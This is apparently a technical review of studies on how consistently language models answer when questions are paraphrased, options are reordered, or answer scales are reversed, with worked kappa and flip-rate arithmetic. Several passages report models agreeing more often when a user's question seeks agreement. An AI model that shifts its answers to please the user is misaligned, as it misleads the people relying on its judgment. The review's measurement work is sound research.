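Agreement of 81% and a kappa of 0.56 imply chance agreement of about 57%. Chance agreement would be 50% with two equally common answers, so skewed answers had little effect on this kappa.

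For 75.9% of the dilemmas, at least four of the five paraphrases received the same answer. Choosing between the two possible answers at random would produce this much agreement for 37.5% of them. With only two possible answers, at least three of the five paraphrases always receive the same one, so the higher share the researchers mention for a threshold of three is not evidence of stability.

The paraphrases reworded only the opening sentence about the brake failure and left the description of the two sides unchanged. A kappa of 0.56 looks fairly low for such a mild change. However, one paraphrase makes the danger sound less severe by describing the two sides as "at risk", whereas in the original one of them is about to die.

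### Two hundred opinion questions

In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 questions about technology, public policy, work culture and education. A language model wrote the questions and five paraphrases of each. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase and adjusted about 7%. The models ran at temperature zero and had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

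The study measures stability in two main ways. The consistency rate is the share of a question's paraphrases that receive its most common answer, averaged over the questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between the answers to the original questions and the answers to the paraphrases.

| Model | Consistency rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | about 90% | 0.665 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 90–91% | 0.642 |
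| DeepSeek Reasoner (2025) | about 91% | 0.638 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | lower | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | lower | 0.307 |

DeepSeek Reasoner has the highest consistency rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest kappa. The differences among the top three models are too small to rank them with only 200 questions. The gap between these three and the other two is much larger, at least by kappa.

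A consistency rate of 90% is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. If a model gives only two different answers, at least three of the five paraphrases must get the same answer, so the rate can't fall below 60%. The random model from earlier, which says "agree" 90% of the time whatever the question, would also average 90%, but its kappa would be zero.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B may have such low kappas because their answers are skewed toward one option. The two models gave the same answer to 92.9% of the prompts, which would be likely if both said "Yes" to nearly everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the other models on only 33% to 48% of the prompts, so it probably chose "No" or "Neither" more often. Alhetelah and Ahmad acknowledge that chance could account for more of the agreement in the two models with low kappas, but they still call them more sensitive to wording. Counting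 how often each model gave each answer would help show whether they are.

The researchers also conclude that a model's training and design matter more for stability than its size. Five models are too few to establish this, especially since only Llama's size is public.

### Questions with a correct answer

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. The models, released between 2022 and 2024, ranged from the small Bloom 560M to Mistral Large. Each question appeared in its original wording and in five paraphrases, with the four options always in the same order. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Across the six versions, it chose three different options for 1.6% to 4.8% of the questions and all four options for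 less than 1%.

A few models probably raised this average by ignoring the questions. Four models, including Falcon 7B and two versions of Bloom, had the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%. Two others came within one percentage point of these scores. A model that always picks the same option number would score like this and be perfectly consistent. If all six did this, the average for the other 28 would be about 64% to 82%.

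The researchers also found that the share of questions that got the same answer in every version fell each time they added a paraphrase, and took this as a sign that paraphrasing confuses the models. But this share can never rise as versions are added, so some decline is unsurprising.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for free-text answers instead of multiple-choice ones. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and two 2025 releases, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, the latter in several sizes. The questions came from two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH-500). They graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the mathematics answers as correct or incorrect.

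The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of questions whose grade varied with the wording.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with more than one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
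| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 78.3% | 11.8% |

Average accuracy stayed within 7.3 percentage points of the original for every model and benchmark, and usually within 5. The grades for individual questions changed far more often. On SimpleQA, many of these changes did not affect accuracy. For example, Qwen 3 1.7B almost never answered correctly, so most of its changes must have been between a wrong answer and no attempt.

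These figures may include variation not caused by wording. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, but commercial models can still give different answers to the same prompt. Language models also graded the factual answers, and a grading error can look like a changed answer.

### How accuracy can stay the same while answers change

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings:

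| | Paraphrase correct | Paraphrase wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original correct** | 50 | 10 |
| **Original wrong** | 10 | 30 |

The model gets 60 questions right with either wording, but 10 answers change from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. The change in accuracy depends on gains minus losses, which is 0 here, while the number of changed results is their sum, 20.

GPT-4o, for example, answered 79.2% of the MATH-500 problems correctly in their original wording. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across all wordings of each problem, accuracy was again 79.2%, but this result differed from the original one for 9.7% of the problems. Since accuracy stayed the same, about 4.9% of the problems must have changed from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

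In the invented example, the model answers 50 questions correctly in both wordings and 70 in at least one. Faghih and colleagues call this difference the reliability gap. They treat the higher figure as an estimate of the model's knowledge, including what it doesn't always retrieve. That estimate is probably too high, because a model that alternates between two plausible answers will sometimes give the right one by chance.

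*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that most models were less accurate on paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse and only one did better. The researchers suggest that models may have memorised the original questions from their training data. But memorisation cannot explain why models also answer some questions correctly only in paraphrased form.

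The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. One wording per question may therefore be enough to rank models by accuracy, even though it does not reliably predict how a model will answer a particular question.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

A changed answer is only a fault if the two questions mean the same thing. In an example from Alhetelah and Ahmad, the original question asks whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase asks whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could think free tuition would be fair but too expensive, and a student with free tuition may still struggle to pay rent, so a model that answers the two questions differently isn't necessarily inconsistent.

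The strength of this objection depends on the type of change. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested four changes to yes/no questions on several open and commercial models: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with antonyms, adding phrases that seek agreement, and strengthening those phrases. Antonyms caused particular trouble, and many models said "Yes" more often when the question sought agreement. The researchers suggest that some of these tendencies are already present after a model's initial training on text, and that later training doesn't fully remove them.

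The objection that a paraphrase changes a question's meaning is weakest for synonyms. If the answer changes when "begin" replaces "start", it's hard to attribute the change to a difference in meaning.

Replacing a word in the question with its antonym should often change the correct answer, so the researcher has to reverse the second answer before comparing the two. As with negation, this works only when exactly one of the two words can apply, which is true of "odd" and "even" but not of "good" and "bad". Otherwise, poor results are weak evidence of inconsistency.

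Negation can have a large effect too. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models whether the ordinary meaning of a term covers a particular case, using nine forms of the question. Adding a negation to a question about agreement shifted the share of "covered" judgments by 44 percentage points for a base Llama model with 70 billion parameters and by 46 for the instruction-tuned one. Some negated questions are unclear even to people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) includes "don't you agree" among its phrasings, but warns that the phrase is ambiguous, so it isn't clear how a tendency to say "Yes" would affect the answers.

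Phrases that seek agreement leave the main claim unchanged but tell the model something about the user. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested this with 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. It compared a neutral question with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and did the same for Willow, so a preference for one name couldn't explain the result. Across 45 models, the effect of adding "right?" ranged from 32 percentage points more agreement to 32 points less. Newer models tended to resist more. A model that agrees less often when the user seeks agreement is also responding to the wording, and averaging across the models would hide this.

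A related study, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), compared how often 106 models agreed after "right?" and after "maybe?". On average, they agreed 27.3 percentage points more often after "maybe?". Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, agreed 32 points less often after "right?" than after a neutral question, and 14 points more often after "maybe?".

A change in meaning could explain part of this gap. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" makes a weaker claim, which is easier to accept if both names are equally good. The researchers also tried "I should go with Luna", which only requires Luna to be good enough. The gap between the two tags was still 20.6 points, so the weaker claim is unlikely to explain all of it.

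### Human checks and human baselines

One way to answer the objection is to have people check the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues first kept only the pairs that GPT-4.1 Mini classified as asking for the same information and in which a second model found that each question implied the other. Five annotators then judged about 1,250 of the remaining pairs. They agreed that the questions asked exactly the same thing for 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs but only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs.

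The researchers repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter that also required GPT-5 to accept each paraphrase. The table shows how often the most common result across wordings differed from the result for the original wording.

| Model | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |

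Faghih and colleagues conclude that faulty paraphrases don't explain their findings. That seems right for the two weaker models, whose figures stayed nearly the same under the stricter filter. But the filter removed about a third of the changes for GPT-4.1 and half of them for GPT-4.1 Mini. As models become more stable, faulty paraphrases may account for a growing share of the remaining changes.

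A small share of paraphrases that change a question's meaning can noticeably raise the flip rate. If 5% of paraphrases do this, about 23% of questions with five paraphrases will have at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). This is similar to the share of questions that received more than one answer in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, although not every change in meaning will change the answer.

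That study left manual checks of its paraphrases for future work. The model writing the paraphrases was instructed to complete any sentence fragments "in a natural way", which may have caused problems in HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, where models choose the best continuation of a passage. If a paraphrase already completes the passage, a different continuation may then fit best.

Checkers can also miss differences that affect how people answer. A human baseline from a split ballot, which gives each wording to a different group of people, tests for such differences directly. Suppose 60% of people say "Yes" to the original question and 57% to the paraphrase, while a model simulating the same population drops from 60% to 40%. A difference in meaning that moves people by three points is unlikely to explain the model's drop of 20. Neither Alhetelah and Ahmad nor Faghih and colleagues collected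 such a baseline.

A human baseline doesn't establish whether a shift in a model's answers is reasonable, because people have response biases too. For example, they may agree with both a statement and its opposite.

### Combining answers to several paraphrases

If a model's answer depends on the wording of a question, one remedy is to ask it several ways and take the most common answer. That answer tends to vary less than a single answer, as it does when the same prompt is run repeatedly.

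Faghih and colleagues found that taking the majority answer across wordings was usually less accurate than using the answer to the original question. Across 52 combinations of 13 models and four benchmarks, the majority answer was less accurate in 39 and more accurate in eight. Voting did protect against bad wordings, however. On GSM8K, the majority answer beat the average accuracy of a single wording for all 13 models, by 2.0 to 5.1 percentage points.

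The researchers also tried self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several paraphrases of the question and then gives one answer with all of them in view. Six of the seven models they tested on part of SimpleQA answered more questions correctly this way. The table shows four of the seven, with the original prompt first in each cell and self-paraphrasing second.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, as a share of attempts |
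|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 3 8B gave more correct answers mainly because they attempted many more questions, and most of the extra answers were wrong. Only GPT-4.1 clearly benefited, and not by much. GPT-4o gave fewer correct answers but was right more often when it did answer. The experiment measured how many answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether self-paraphrasing makes a model more stable.

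Another kind of voting made answers less stable. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested having models write out their reasoning five times for each prompt and taking the most common answer. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. One method, Flip-Flop Consistency, uses the majority answer across several wordings as the training target, so it doesn't need an answer key. In *RoParQ*, fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made small models about as consistent as much larger ones.

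A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. If most wordings of a question lead to the wrong answer, training the model on its majority answer will teach it to give that answer to the wordings it used to get right. To tell whether the training worked, researchers need to measure both accuracy and agreement, using questions and styles of paraphrase that the model didn't see during training.

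## Stability under reordering of options

Reordering the options does not change the meaning of most questions, so a changed answer is harder to justify than it would be after a paraphrase. Lists with an option such as "none of the above" are an exception. A model may favor a position, a label or a particular word such as "no", and researchers need a different change to the prompt to detect each preference.

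### Varying position and letter separately

Ok and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school science question that asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3 Mini, a small 2024 model, answered "A" in all four rotations of the options, so it chose heat, electrical, solar and light in turn. It may have favoured the first position or the letter A, but we can't tell which from these prompts because A always came first. The table shows other ways to change the list of options.

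| Version | Options in the order listed | What changes for "heat" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A. heat; B. light; C. solar; D. electrical | |
| Texts move, letters stay | A. electrical; B. heat; C. light; D. solar | position and letter |
| Texts move with their letters | D. electrical; A. heat; B. light; C. solar | position only |
| Letters move, texts stay | B. heat; C. light; D. solar; A. electrical | letter only |
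| No letters, texts move | electrical; heat; light; solar | position only |

As with renumbered scales, the unusual look of a list that starts with B or D might itself affect the answers.

*PageRecall* (2026) reports that a system chose D, which was also the last option, for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. The researchers then moved the answer texts between the letters, keeping the letters in place, and took a majority vote. This can reduce the effect of the preference but does not show its cause.

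Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* that GPT-4 and InstructGPT were sensitive to option order on five benchmarks. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They attributed the models' bias toward certain options mainly to the letters that label the options, because removing the letters usually made the bias much smaller.

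The relative strength of a model's letter and position preferences can vary by subject. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model. In abstract algebra, changing only the letters altered 59% of its answers, and changing only the order altered 26%. In conceptual physics, the figures were 50% and 80%. In elementary mathematics, changing both altered 84% of its answers. Random guessing among four options would change the answer 75% of the time, so the model probably often kept to the same letter or position.

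Findings also differ on which options models favour. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study that found a preference for option A across 43 models and another that found a preference for the last option. It concludes that the preference is specific to each model.

Unstable labels can affect a study's conclusions. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) used three sizes of Llama 3.1 to sort 816 biomedical abstracts by type of contribution. Li reordered the option texts while keeping the letters in place, reordered the texts together with their letters, and asked what the main contribution was *not*. Depending on the version, 10.5% to 25.4% of the 8B model's labels changed. Li then used the labels to compare how often technical advances and new findings were cited by other papers. The difference was not significant with the 8B model's original labels (p = 0.615), but technical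 advances had significantly fewer citations when Li used the model's labels from one of the reordered lists (p = 0.010).

### Moving the correct answer to one letter

When questions have correct answers, a researcher can put every correct answer at A, then every correct answer at B, and so on. The accuracy range is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across the letters.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, did this with English questions from MMLU. The table shows the accuracy range in percentage points for four models, with any built-in reasoning mode turned off.

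| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B (2025) | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |

The examples in the prompt greatly increased the range for Qwen3 1.7B. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the option letters. GPT-5.2's range also varied by language. With step-by-step reasoning, it was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

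The accuracy range is a lower limit on the flip rate. If accuracy falls by 15.3 points when the correct answers move, the model must have changed its answer on at least 15.3% of the questions. As with paraphrases, gains and losses can cancel out, so many answers can change even when the range is small.

### Flip rate and positional skew

Ok and colleagues show exactly how the flip rate relates to a model's uneven choice of answer letters. They tested 41 open-weight checkpoints (released versions of models) from 2024 and 2025, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options. The letters stayed in their usual order, so the test measures position and label preferences together.

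With four options, the relationship follows in four steps:

1. If the model always chooses the same option for a question, that option moves through all four positions. The answers to a stable question are therefore one A, one B, one C and one D.
2. Let F be the flip rate and g_r the share of answers to the flipped questions that fall on letter r. The share of *all* answers on that letter is f_r = (1 − F) × 1/4 + F × g_r.
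3. Subtracting 1/4 from both sides gives f_r − 1/4 = F × (g_r − 1/4). Each letter's distance from an even share is F times its distance among the flipped questions alone.
4. The standard deviation across the letters is the root of the average squared distance, so it shrinks by the same factor.

This gives:

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

The unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The positional skew is the same quantity for the flipped questions only, and neither measure requires an answer key.

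Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, each with its options in four rotated orders. It is stable on 80 of them and always answers "A" to the other 20.

| Answers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 stable questions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 questions always answered "A" | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of total | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The flip rate is 0.20. For the flipped questions, the shares are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the skew is:

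√((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4) = 0.433

The unevenness is 0.20 × 0.433 = 0.087. Calculating it directly from the last row also gives √((0.15² + 3 × 0.05²)/4) = 0.087.

A much less stable model can have the same unevenness. If a second model flips on 60 questions, and half of its answers to them are "A" while the rest are split equally among the other letters, its skew is only 0.144. The totals are again 160, 80, 80 and 80, so the unevenness is still 0.087. If the preferences on different questions cancel out completely, the unevenness is zero even though many answers change.

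The formula requires balanced orders, in which every option appears equally often at each position. The original order and its reverse aren't enough to balance a four-option list, so even perfectly stable answers can look uneven.

Testing only the four rotations also misses some flips. Ok and colleagues ran eight of the checkpoints on four benchmarks in all 24 option orders. The average flip rate was 47.2%, compared with 37.7% with rotations alone.

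### Kappa for knowledge questions

In the first example, each stable question has an agreement of 1. Each question always answered "A" has an agreement of 0, because "A" was a different option in every ordering. Observed agreement is therefore 0.80.

For chance agreement, the researcher recodes each answer to the option's number in the original list. If the stable answers fall equally on options 1 to 4, each number receives a quarter of all the answers. Chance agreement is then 0.25, and:

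kappa = (0.80 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.73

But "option 2" means "light" in the question about radiators and something unrelated in the next question, so the chance term is only a convention here. Suppose the test's author had always listed the correct answer first, and the 80 stable answers were all correct. Option 1 would then receive 85% of the recoded answers, chance agreement would be 0.73, and kappa would fall to 0.26, even though the model would be just as stable.

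Free-marginal kappa, whose chance agreement is always 0.25 with four options, avoids this problem. Opinion questions with a shared scale don't have it.

### Which questions flip

More accurate models changed their answers less often. Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy across all combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

The correlation between accuracy and flip rate is partly arithmetic. A question that flips must have at least one wrong answer among its four rotations, so a model with 95% accuracy can flip on at most 20% of the questions. For four-option questions, this limit disappears at accuracies of 75% or less, but the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

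Flips were also more common when the model's two most probable options were close in probability. For a typical combination of checkpoint and benchmark, if we pick one flipped question and one stable question at random, the flipped question has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The pattern was weaker (76%) but still held among questions the model got wrong in every rotation, so accuracy alone doesn't explain it.

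When options are reordered, the same model will therefore change its answers more often on a test with many questions it is unsure about than on one with mostly easy questions. The same model will probably also change its answers more often on opinion questions where it has no strong preference.

### Correcting a letter preference or combining two orders

Researchers can try to remove the effect of order after collecting the model's probabilities. One method, called prior correction, divides out the model's general preference for each letter. Zheng and colleagues developed a version called PriDe, which works as follows:

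1. Ask a small sample of the questions in every rotation.
2. For each question and letter, take the geometric mean of the letter's probabilities over the rotations. Every option appears once under every letter, so under PriDe's assumptions the effect of the options' content is the same for each letter, and the differences that remain reflect the letter preference.
3. Rescale these values to add up to 1 for each question, then average them over the sample.
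4. Divide the letter probabilities for the remaining questions by this estimate and choose the highest result.

In the radiator example, when heat was at B, Phi-3 Mini gave A (electrical) a probability of 0.56 and heat 0.44. If its estimated preference is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter, the corrected scores are 0.56/0.4 = 1.4 for electrical and 0.44/0.2 = 2.2 for heat, so the answer becomes heat, which is correct. When heat was at D, A (light) had a probability of 0.68 and heat 0.32. The corrected scores are 1.7 and 1.6, so the answer is still A. The answers no longer all fall on A, but the question still counts as flipped.

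Another method, the reversal product, pairs each order of the options with its reverse. With four options, the one at A moves to D and the one at B moves to C. The researcher multiplies each option's probabilities in the two orders, then chooses the option with the largest product.

A letter preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out when each option's log scores are summed over the original order and its reverse. For example, if the letters add 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the log score, every option gains a total of 0. But if the outer letters each add 1 and the inner letters each subtract 1, the preference doesn't cancel, because the two outer options gain a total of 2 and the two inner options lose 2.

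Ok and colleagues compared the methods on benchmarks with at least three options. The first two rows of the table are geometric means.

| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Change in positional skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy range (percentage points) | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
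| Pairs of models whose accuracy ranking depends on the order | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in share of stable wrong answers (percentage points) | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product reduce the accuracy range by similar amounts, but far fewer answers change under reordering with the reversal product. PriDe mainly changes which letters the unstable answers fall on.

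Some of that extra stability comes from the model repeating the same mistake. Under the reversal product, the model stopped flipping its answers to 15.9% of the questions, and it settled on a wrong option for about two in five of these. In nine out of ten such cases, it had already chosen that wrong option most often before the correction. All these questions would count as improvements under kappa.

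Both methods need token probabilities. For models that return only text, *GYROval* recommends presenting the options in several orders. In *PageRecall*, accuracy rose from 84% to 92% with a majority vote, but the gain came from only four changed answers.

### A preference for "yes" or "no"

A model's answer to a yes/no question may depend on its preference for one of the words. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with statements. Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In a neutral version, a model might label a contract clause "Valid" or "Void". Other versions were worded "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

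The study concludes that in English, models tend to choose the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The table shows the counts for the 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Second option, neutral question | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Both "No" counts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
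| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

The conclusion relies on comparing both "No" columns with the first column of counts. All five models said "No" to the "agree" question more often than they had chosen the second option, and four also did so for the "disagree" question. But the "disagree" comparison treats opposite answers as the same, because choosing the second option means rejecting the statement, while answering "No" to "Do you disagree?" means accepting it.

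A better check is to add the two "No" counts. A consistent model would answer "No" to exactly one of the two questions about each text, or 3,394 times in total. Four of the models answered "No" far less often than that, which suggests a bias towards "yes" on this pair of questions. GPT-4o answered "No" only slightly more often than a consistent model would.

The counts show that rejecting the statement was more common in both versions than under the neutral question. A position preference could partly explain this, because the neutral question always listed the accepting answer first. The study found no clear pattern in German and Polish.

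### Separating stance, word and position

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used a design that separates these effects. Ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judged 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice someone for the greater good. Varying the reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, and the study made about 1.35 million calls in total.

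Some versions of the question asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Suppose a model favours the action in 10% of its answers when "yes" means favouring it, and in 70% when "no" does. The difference, 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60, measures the model's bias towards "no". Its stance is 0.10 + 0.70 − 1 = −0.20, on a scale from −1 (always against) to +1 (always for). The bias cancels out of the stance because it raises one share and lowers the other.

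This pull could still come from the word or from its place in the prompt, so Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. The average pull over the two orders is the effect of the word, and half the difference between them is the effect of position.

With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's results imply a pull of −0.49 when "no" came first. The word effect is therefore (−0.91 − 0.49)/2 = −0.70. The position effect is (−0.91 + 0.49)/2 = −0.21, which is a preference for the word listed last.

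Even a balanced yes/no test can miss a model's preference for affirming the question. "Yes" is always the affirmative answer, so a preference for the word "no" could hide the preference for affirming. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for the affirmative answer.

| Model, without reasoning | Total pull, "yes" first | Word | Position | Preference for affirming, with neutral labels |
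|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

The usual test would show a severe problem in the two Claude models and almost none in GPT-5.6 Luna. But with neutral labels, GPT-5.6 Luna had the strongest preference of any configuration for affirming the question. This preference also appeared with other sets of labels and at every reasoning setting, although more reasoning reduced it.

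As with option order, the effects were largest on close calls. Huang models the probability that a model favours the action as:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, estimated separately from numerical ratings. The strength of the pull, m, is added in one version and subtracted in the other, and s is larger for models whose answers depend less sharply on their stance. If m and s are both 0.2, the two versions give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 when θ is 0, and 0.99 and 0.95 when θ is 0.8. A test made up mostly of one-sided dilemmas would therefore make this model look stable.

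These estimates are less certain than the number of calls suggests, because the main comparisons use only 18 dilemmas. Some replies from the two Claude models in the table were also unusable.

Huang also removed the answer words and labels from the prompt, let models state their decisions in their own words, and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. For a typical configuration, the resulting stances correlated at 0.87 with the numerical ratings.

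## Stability under reversal of the answer scale

Reversing a scale is a form of reordering that moves every option to the opposite side, except a middle option, which stays in place. Agreement figures from a reversed scale are therefore easy to misread if the researcher forgets to recode the answers or the model often picks the middle.

### How recoding mistakes and midpoint answers distort kappa

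Suppose a model answers 100 items on a five-point scale, once in the original version and once with both the list and the numbering reversed. It answers "1" to half of the items and "5" to the other half, and gives each item the same number after the reversal. After recoding, every item has two opposite answers, so kappa is −1, as it was for the model that always picks the first option.

Without recoding, the same replies match perfectly. A model that keeps its meaning and changes its numbers has the opposite problem:

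| Model | Kappa after recoding | Kappa without recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same number | −1 | 1 |
| Keeps the same meaning | 1 | −1 |

Reading a few raw replies will usually show whether a kappa near −1 comes from the model or from a recoding mistake.

If a model replies "1" to everything, agreement without recoding the reversed answers is 100% and kappa is undefined. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, found that the Norwegian model NorMistral 7B almost always output "1" until they ended the prompt with "Svar:" ("Answer:").

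Midpoint answers make a model look more stable, because recoding leaves them unchanged. Suppose a model picks the midpoint for a share m of the items in both versions, and the first-listed end of the scale for the rest. Observed agreement is m. The midpoint receives a share m of all recoded answers and each end receives (1 − m)/2, so:

P_e = m² + (1 − m)²/2

Kappa then simplifies to (3m − 1)/(3m + 1).

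| Share of midpoint answers | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −1.00 |
| 20% | 20% | −0.25 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.46 |

In the last row, kappa would count as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, yet every answer away from the midpoint moves to the opposite end. The researcher can reveal this by recalculating agreement without the items that received the midpoint both times, which here reduces it to zero. The researcher should report both figures, since the midpoint may be the model's real position on some items.

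Reversing the scale is an especially weak test of stability when the scale has only three points. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* includes a question on whether people being too easily offended is a major problem, a minor problem or not a problem. "Minor problem" is option B in both orders, so a model that always answers B would appear perfectly stable.

### Nine models on the World Values Survey

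Rupprecht and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of reversal. They put 62 questions to nine models under 12 conditions, 25 times each, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The models date from 2024 or earlier and range from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Instead of kappa, they measured robustness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p_j and q_j are the shares of answer j in the replies to two prompts, the divergence is:

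sum over j of p_j × log(p_j/q_j)

A question counted as fully robust if its divergence was zero, which happens only when the shares are identical. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were often fully robust on more than half of the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B averaged less than 5%.

This criterion is hard to meet for a model whose answers are partly random. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and altering the prompt has no effect. Two sets of 25 replies will contain the same number of each answer only about 14% of the time. When Rupprecht and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, the smaller models also varied more, so some of these models' apparent sensitivity is probably random variation.

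Reversing the scale reduced robustness more than removing the refusal option or adding the plea not to refuse. In all nine models, an option was chosen more often when it moved from first place to last. For Llama 3.1 8B, its frequency rose more than 20-fold, but the size of the change in percentage points depends on the starting frequency. A rise from 1% to 20% and a rise from 4% to 80% are both 20-fold. The option's number seems to have changed along with its place, so the result may combine a position preference with a label preference.

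Combining a paraphrase with a reversed scale had the largest effect in every model except Phi-3.5 Mini, but the two changes don't necessarily reinforce each other. If each change alone left half of the questions fully robust, and the effects were independent, the two together would leave a quarter.

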